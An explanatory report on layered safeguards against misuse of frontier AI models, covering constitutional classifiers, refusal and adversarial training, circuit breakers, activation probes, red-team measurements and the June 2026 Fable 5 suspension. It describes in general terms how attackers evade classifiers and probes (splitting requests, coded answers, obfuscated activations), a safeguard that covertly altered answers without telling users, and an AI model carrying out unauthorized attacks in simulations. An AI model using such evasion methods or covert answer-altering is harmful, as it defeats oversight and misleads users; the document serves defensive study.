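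Access rules also depend on what the company can find out about its customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from both new models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Identity checks don't stop a thief who takes an approved customer's login, or the model itself. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing its parameters.

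### Classifiers trained from written rules

An input classifier needs many labelled examples of dangerous requests, and of harmless requests that look similar. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write the examples. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The rest of the process, developed at Anthropic, works as follows:

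1. A language model that has had no training to refuse writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and paraphrases these texts and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to give a disguised request the same label as a plain one.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and invents new ones, which also go into the training data.
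4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model to tell harmful material from harmless.

If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and generate new training data. The list of permitted content matters as much as the forbidden list, because it teaches the classifier to distinguish harmless requests, such as chemistry homework, from forbidden ones. The main running cost is the computing needed to pass every request through a second model.

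An input classifier checks only the request, so it fails when the request looks innocent. In Anthropic's tests, attackers often reworded a forbidden question to sound like ordinary science. Adding the input classifier to a model with only refusal training still cut the success rate from about 14% to 2% on a sample of prompts from people who had been trying to break the system.

### Training the model to refuse

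If a request gets past the input classifier, the model may still refuse it. Developers train the model to do this by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding refusals later in training. This training changes the model's parameters, so it adds almost no computation to each answer. Xu and colleagues give this as one reason retraining is among the most common defences in the research literature, although developers must repeat it for every new model.

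Refusal training stops a person who simply asks, but it is weak against a determined attacker. In the sample just mentioned, about 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, only slightly more than the 14% that succeeded against the model that had it. Both figures are low because the attackers had often changed the question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. On a separate set of machine-generated jailbreaks, refusal training alone let 86% through.

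**Adversarial training on jailbreaks** applies the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues to text. A program searches for prompts that draw out harmful answers, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The developer can train only against attacks they can generate. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model against the automated prompt search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. The model became highly resistant to that search but gained much less protection against attacks in which another language model rewrote the request in normal prose.

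In latent adversarial training, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) proposed, the simulated attacker changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of searching through words. Activations can change by small amounts, as pixels can, so the developer can define the permitted changes and search them efficiently. But a small change in activations may not correspond to any prompt that a person could type, and a real prompt may cause a much larger change.

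**Circuit breakers** also work on activations. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to disrupt the model's processing whenever it began to produce harmful material, whatever prompt had led it there. Suppose a harmful text produces activations $h$ in the original model and $h'$ in the model under training. The training minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

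The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the training turns the new activations away from the old ones. For harmless text, a second term penalizes any distance between $h$ and $h'$, which preserves the model's ordinary abilities. If a jailbreak then gets the model to start a harmful answer, the text tends to break down into nonsense.

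This method requires examples of harmful content, but no list of attacks. In the original tests it cut the success rate of many automated attacks by roughly 90%. Later the same year, Li, Han and colleagues, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack several such defences, including a circuit-breaker model, over whole conversations. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated, one-message attacks. Circuit breakers thus followed the same pattern as the broken image defences.

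**Training a model to reason about its rules** is a third approach. Usually, a model is shown examples of refusals and must infer the policy from them. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught the policy directly. They gave a model a request and the relevant written rules, and had it reason about how the rules applied before it answered. A second model, which could also read the rules, graded the results. The researchers then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the best reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without being shown them. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that the grader judged to follow the rules.

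OpenAI's o1 models, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models and also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving both at once is unusual, but it makes sense here because rewording a request to disguise it may not change which rule applies. The extra reasoning uses computing time on every answer. The model is also still reasoning about text the attacker wrote, so a convincing false context can lead it to the wrong conclusion.

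### Reading the answer as the model writes it

Chatbot users see an answer appear a few words at a time, so a company can't easily wait until it is complete before checking it. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the system stops the answer. On the sample of attackers' prompts, adding this output classifier to the input classifier reduced the share that succeeded from 2% to 0.5%.

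For a harder test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It estimates that 183 of them actively took part and spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They knew how the system was built and had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

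None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six, but many of these exploited the automatic grader, for example by producing very long answers that mentioned enough of the expected points. When Anthropic counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. One report seemed to succeed completely, but a software fault had released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier raised the alarm, so the attacker would have got the text even though the classifier had worked.

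The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for any company to tolerate in a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper, less strict version aimed only at chemical weapons, and tested it on 5,681 machine-made jailbreaks of kinds left out of its training data. The new version reduced the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to under 5%, while refusing an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and adding 23.7% to computing costs.

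These two sets of results describe different systems, though people often quote them together. People attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, whereas the practical system faced only automated attacks. The range of weapons covered also matters. The false positive rate was about 1.74% when the developers applied the improved method to the full range instead of chemical weapons alone.

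### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first investigated how skilled attackers got past the earlier design. Some attackers spread a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking text, so that the input classifier never processed it as a whole. Others had the model answer in coded language, which the output classifier could not interpret without the question. These disguises also confuse the model. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two of these attacks. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that do even less damage to the model's answers.

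Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers. They then added a smaller classifier that reads all traffic first and passes the suspicious part, about 10%, to the exchange classifier for a decision. The smaller classifier's false alarms do little harm because they lead to a second check, not a refusal.

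For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation. A probe is a linear classifier, like the toy spam filter, but its features are the activations that the guarded model has already computed. The team calculates that for one open-weight model of 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

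Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because the labels apply to whole answers. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and one of them then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, which lets it rate the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

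The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier are more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, even though all of them learned from the same kind of data. This is some evidence that a company can build the monitors Greenblatt's plan needed, which no single trick would fool. However, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attackers with access to a model's internals could often hide harmful activity from a probe completely, though customers of a closed model don't have that access.

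The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
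| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well established. The improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. It compares 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

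The estimated gain in robustness is based on very few jailbreaks. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak. If the system had been as weak as the older design, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. No one in this programme found a jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. The same was true of the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

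### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose that harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by 2.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
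|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 16% |

If nobody used disguises, a threshold of 2 would be reasonable, and a threshold of 1 would annoy customers for little benefit. When requests are disguised, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the share missed from a half to a sixth. A better classifier would move the averages further apart and make the choice easier, but with any given classifier, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives in advance, then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

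The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it makes sense when

$$p \times \text{cost of a missed attack} \;>\; (1-p) \times \text{cost of a wrong block}$$

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, the company should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If it can reduce the harm of a wrong block tenfold, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, so it can block much more.

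Anthropic did both of these things with Fable 5. It made wrong blocks less disruptive by passing blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's own apps this happens automatically, with a notice to the user. Programs that call the model directly get a refusal and a reason by default, but their developers can turn on the fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose this approach because Opus 4.8 is not capable enough to complete the high-risk requests. The arrangement is therefore only as safe as Opus 4.8 with its own safeguards.

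Anthropic also deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin". In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes four categories of use:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as breaking into a network to test its security, are daily work for professionals but look just like a real attack. Anthropic blocks these too, until it has better ways of knowing who is asking.
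- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other available tools can already find, mostly help defenders. Anthropic blocks a large fraction of them anyway, and they make up much of the margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging or installing security updates, should get through, though some do not.

A jailbreak that lowers a request's score slightly may then unlock only a request in the margin, which was unlikely to be dangerous anyway. The attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach the prohibited uses. The spam filter's developer did the same thing by requiring a score of 5 instead of 0. But nobody knows how far the best jailbreak can shift a score, so Anthropic has to guess how wide the margin should be.

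The classifiers follow the 2026 design, in which a probe checks all traffic and a larger model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained them on examples of forbidden cybersecurity work and on attacks generated by automated red-teamers, and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. In a standard test of writing software exploits, which was not an attempt to defeat the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

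In early data from Anthropic, up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions had at least one fallback, a high rate compared with the 0.05% of queries in the test by Cunningham and colleagues. Sessions and queries are different units, and Fable 5's classifiers cover many more subjects, including most of biology and chemistry. But Anthropic clearly accepted many more false alarms than before, and said it did so to launch sooner.

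Anthropic has since adjusted the margin in both directions. After the suspension in June, it trained a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind the government's order more than 99% of the time, but flags harmless coding more often. In August it narrowed the biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Its help page still advises against using the model for professional biology, because Anthropic expects a large fraction of questions about subjects such as virology and drug design to trigger the fallback. Fable 5.1, released in September, allows some searching for software flaws that its predecessor blocked, according to its system card.

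One of Fable 5's original safeguards altered a narrow set of requests for help with building advanced AI models, or steered the model's answers to them, without telling the user. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls this a serious mistake and notes that Anthropic replaced it with the visible fallback within 48 hours, after strong protests. Hidden safeguards deny attackers the feedback that worried Greenblatt, but they also leave honest users unable to tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best effort.

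### Searching the records afterwards

Classifiers that judge one exchange at a time can miss decomposition attacks. To detect these attacks, a company has to keep records and look for patterns across an account. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that use the models through other companies' cloud services. It promises not to train models on these records, to log every time an employee reads them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

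The records also help staff repair the other layers. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, staff can check whether anyone has already used it. They can also find harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly blocked. Keeping the records reduces privacy and hurts sales to customers with confidential data. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that the policy has "real costs for us with customers".

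This layer usually acts after the model has answered, so it prevents harm only if the attacker still needs more from the model or has yet to act. Keeping records for 30 days is also short for some projects. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example needed 60 days to get his requests past the safeguards. By then, the company would have deleted the first half of the evidence unless something had already drawn attention to him.

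### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading American developers also run a check that takes little compute before one that takes more. Cunningham and colleagues describe the systems OpenAI deployed in 2025, in which a fast classifier first determines only whether the content is about biology. If it is, a more compute-intensive classifier examines it. Anthropic's first stage checks directly for harmful exchanges and jailbreaks.

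OpenAI's question, whether a conversation is about biology, is easier to answer, and an attacker has to hide the conversation's subject as well as its purpose. But every honest biologist also triggers the second stage, so the company pays for many more full checks. The added cost matters less for a general chatbot, where few people ask about biology, than for a laboratory's research assistant.

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, uses probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini, the company's main model. Probes trained on short texts did badly on very long ones, where a small harmful part can go undetected among thousands of harmless tokens. New designs and more varied training data helped, and the best results for the money came from pairing a probe with a language model that checked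 the uncertain cases. This work informed the probes Google now runs on the public version of Gemini.

### What came from robustness research, and what from computer security

Robustness research supplied most of the training methods. A developer who has a language model invent jailbreaks and trains a classifier on them is doing adversarial training, using the language model instead of the calculus that finds the worst change to an image. Developers also test on unfamiliar attacks and tell the attackers in those tests how the defence works, which are practices that robustness researchers learned from broken defences.

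Most of the surrounding measures are ordinary computer security. Companies vetted users, limited their permissions, kept logs and issued emergency fixes long before chatbots existed. Anthropic ran its attack competitions through HackerOne, which has long organized rewards for people who report software flaws.

Sharma and colleagues compare their layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from research on industrial accidents, in which a disaster happens when the holes in all the slices line up by chance. The comparison is a little too comforting, since an attacker deliberately looks for a place where they line up.

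Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, applies only in part. Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers and examples of the rules behind them, but keeps the parameters and some details of the training secret. A company can replace the secret part within weeks by retraining the classifier, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Unlike changing a bank's key, though, this inconvenienced honest customers, because the new classifier interrupted more of their routine programming.

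## How strong are the safeguards, and how is their strength measured?

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none worked as a universal jailbreak. Before OpenAI launched it that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found universal jailbreaks for the model's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Both results are credible because the two groups imitated different attackers.

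### What the numbers measure

Testers usually report the attack success rate, the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or the money an attacker would have to spend to find one.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. It is easy to calculate, and it allows comparisons between models if testers use the same attacks and judge the answers in the same way. But it is an average, so a rate of 5% may mean that every attack works one time in twenty or that one attack in twenty works every time. The second case is much better for an attacker, who can find the attack that works and keep using it. The rate also doesn't account for persistence. An attacker with a 1% chance per try will probably succeed at least once in 100 independent tries.

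A success rate may also describe only one layer of the defence. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes this to better refusal training. The classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol may have blocked much of the other 41%, so the refusal rate doesn't measure how often the whole product fails.

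The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a better measure of how well safeguards would hold up against a serious attacker, but it depends on the expert's skill and knowledge of the system. A novice would need longer, and someone who finds a finished jailbreak online would need almost no time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies uses hours throughout but calls them a rough metric.

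Measuring the cost of an attack in money makes it possible to compare human labour with automated search, but the total depends on what the tester counts. FAR.AI's figures include what an attacker who already has its software would pay for queries, but not the work of building that software.

### Why a list of old attacks is a weak test

The easiest test is to run a list of known attacks. A benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, for example, applies widely shared jailbreaks to a system and reports how much worse the system does than on harmful requests without a jailbreak. A bad score is informative because anyone could have found those attacks, but a system may score well only because its developer has seen the list.

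A model can get a perfect score on a list of known attacks while stronger attacks still succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 65% of a set of known prompt injections against ChatGPT's connections to other services, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91% of stronger attacks in largely the same format, aimed at web search and other tools.

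In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' inventors had reported success rates near zero. Five years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had done much the same to thirteen defences for image classifiers. Most of the twelve later defences were single techniques tested alone, so the result doesn't give a success rate for a commercial system with several layers of defence. But it is a strong reason to distrust a near-zero rate from any test in which the attacker couldn't adapt to the defence.

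### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives the best-known evidence of progress. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards with a public attack. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

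That is real progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. Davies says that recent models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak, so another pair of models might have shown a much smaller increase, or none. UK AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

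Protection also varies within a single model. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in a narrow set of dangers. This comparison supports him better than the 40-fold rise does, because both times come from the same model, with the same general ability. Investment may not be the whole explanation, though, because UK AISI points out that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend without inconveniencing customers. Far more people have an honest reason to ask about hacking than about enhancing a virus.

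UK AISI's later published results are mostly about cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing and repair, and the testers found universal jailbreaks in every round. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

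Its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without permission, rather than jailbreaks, so it doesn't extend this series. OpenAI itself claims that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks, citing internal and external testing.

The drop from seven hours for a 2025 model to six for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker, because the seven hours were for biology and the six were for cybersecurity, which companies had defended less. Davies says his team also developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so the number of hours could stay constant even if both sides improved a lot.

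The testers also had help that a criminal would lack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policies, and immediately showed them how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In earlier biology tests, OpenAI also gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and selectively turned off mitigations and enforcement. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer and could lose his account along the way. Unlike Clymer and colleagues' calculation, the institute's published hours don't include time lost to bans. This access helps testers find holes before someone else does, but it makes their hours a poor estimate of how long a real attack would take.

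### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Comparing companies' safeguards requires attacking all their models in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI did this with the flagship models of four companies. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possible ones, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

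The attacks had to get answers to harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It tested those that succeeded on at least half with another 24, and used the full set of 72 only for attacks that also passed this second stage. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in one or more domains.

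| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 attacks chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

The gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The expert's attacks were also universal much more often than the random ones, at 77% compared with about 6% against Grok 4.5, and 46% compared with 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert chose the combinations from general experience, without tailoring them to either model.

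The $58 and $278 figures are FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, but an attacker may need only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first jailbreak and confirming that it is reliable, counting near-duplicates as variations on one idea. Their estimates, which vary by domain, range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both methods put the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Measured by the cost of a first reliable jailbreak, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

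The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would succeed. FAR.AI used a similar rule to calculate the least an attacker should expect to spend. The same bound, $14,200, appears for every model and domain in which the random search found no successful attack, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It therefore depends on how much FAR.AI searched and can't distinguish a model that would cost $15,000 to break from one that would cost millions. The headline spread of "over a hundredfold" has the same limitation because one end of it is a lower bound.

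FAR.AI argues that the model with the weakest safeguards matters most, because an attacker refused by one model can try another. That seems right for knowledge that all four models have. It applies less to abilities that only the best-protected models have, where the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still offer some protection even if Grok has few.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often safeguards wrongly refuse honest users, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, notes that safety evaluations rarely balance robustness against wrongful refusals. This omission matters particularly for Fable 5, since some of its resistance probably came from its wide safety margin.

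### How GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI deliberately excluded methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses, because running such searches for thousands of attacks would have been too expensive. UK AISI's experts did adapt their attacks, and they could see the monitor's reasoning. Timing may also have contributed, since FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks UK AISI reported and had released the model on 9 July.

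The prices don't conflict either. FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 applies to someone drawing random combinations from its collection, and is not an estimate of what a skilled person would charge. Ten hours of an expert's time, at an assumed $200 an hour, would cost $2,000.

A success rate of zero can apply to only one attack, as OpenAI's internal testing shows. The company tried the best universal jailbreak it had found on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, this fell to 10%, and after further repairs to 0% "for this attack", in OpenAI's words. The search for new attacks is becoming automated. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on it before the launch, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks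 against the best-defended systems.

The evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards work well against people who collect and recombine known tricks, but much less well against experts who can study the system. Most would-be criminals are presumably not experts, but they could still use an expert's jailbreak until the company finds and blocks it.

### Do larger models become robust by themselves?

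Davies says that his team has not seen greater size or intelligence become the main source of improvement in models' robustness, though people expected something like that when he entered the field. A more capable model might, for example, understand that a story about a chemist is a request for a weapon. If robustness came automatically with size or intelligence, research on safeguards would matter less.

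In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), FAR.AI tested whether larger models are more robust to attacks, using open-weight model families with a wide range of sizes on simple tasks such as recognizing spam. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust, but they benefited more from that training than smaller models did. Even the largest were tiny by present standards, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of size than about any model now on sale.

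Using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, UK AISI compared deployed models' resistance to attack with their scores on a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was slight (R² = 0.097), so differences in science scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute also says that capability can weaken safeguards, because a capable model may be able to converse with an attacker in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

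*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), the most recent study, similarly concludes that size does not predict robustness, but on weaker evidence. It tested seven open-weight models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. One with 7 billion gave at least partly harmful answers 62% of the time, twice the rate of the smallest. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, which is fairly strong, but with only seven models, a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance. The study therefore neither establishes an effect of size nor rules one out.

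Capability may also help more indirectly. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, because they, or a monitor reading their reasoning, have more opportunity to notice the attempt. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, had worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently. It links his change of view partly to the rise of reasoning. But a company still has to train the model to use its reasoning this way, or build the monitor. Improvements can also be limited to particular domains. An expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did about as badly as the old one, or worse, in the other four domains.

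### Judges, samples and moving products

Nearly all these results depend on software that classifies answers as harmful or not, since people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. The software can be badly wrong. Niloy and Rahaman first used a simple program that searched for stock refusal phrases and counted most other answers as successful attacks. Attacks succeeded by this measure 16.8% of the time on Llama 3 and 40.8% on Llama 3.1, two Meta models of the same size. A reader could easily have concluded that Meta's safety training had got worse.

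This happened mainly because the program recognized refusals with straight apostrophes, as in "I can't", but missed those with curly ones, and Llama 3.1 had written at least 49 of its 250 answers that way. When Niloy and Rahaman had a language model judge the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

The replacement judge also has problems. Across all seven models, it rated 29.1% of answers as harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. Either number would be accurate in a headline. Niloy and Rahaman chose the broader definition after seeing the results, and they had not yet properly checked the judge against human ratings.

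Timm and colleagues checked their automated judges against 600 answers labelled by members of FAR.AI's red team. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, they missed 20 of 60 real successes. If that error applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% that FAR.AI required. The errors can't be quite that even, because FAR.AI found ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect the comparison between models, which is plausible for a gap as large as 385 to zero.

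The human labellers also lacked the expertise to judge whether the answers were correct. They checked that an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess. Jailbreaks used to make models noticeably less accurate, and a confident but mistaken recipe might delay a criminal. The small gap between OpenAI's results, 83.0% against 83.6%, suggests that developers should no longer count on this loss of accuracy.

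Small samples are a problem mainly in academic work. Niloy and Rahaman tried each of their defences on 20 prompts per model. If 10 of 20 attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, so a test of this size can detect only very large effects. When successful attacks rose from 10 to 12 under one defence, they rightly drew no strong conclusion from it.

Jailbreaks, unlike the small changes in the image experiments, have no natural limit, and larger samples don't solve this problem. A report that testers found nothing is therefore incomplete unless it states how much time, money and access they had.

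Even a careful result may be impossible to repeat. A company can change its classifiers without changing the model's name, as OpenAI did while UK AISI was testing GPT-5.5. Testers also withhold the attacks that worked, with good reason. FAR.AI gives its full report only to governments, developers and established security researchers who ask for it, so most readers cannot check the details. Academics often prefer open-weight models because these stay the same, but results on them can still vary. Niloy and Rahaman ran each prompt only once, with random variation in the answers, and warn that their results may not reproduce exactly. Open-weight models also lack the outer layers of classifiers and account bans that make commercial models hard to break.

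## When is a jailbreak serious enough to act on?

Determined testers get past most safeguards eventually, so companies and governments need a way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks. Neither side denied that the jailbreak worked, but the industry had no agreed way to measure its severity.

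### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

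*Fable's Return and Fallout* records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to selected US organizations on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in the negotiations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI. Export controls were an odd tool for this problem because they sort users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak under the order.

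### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

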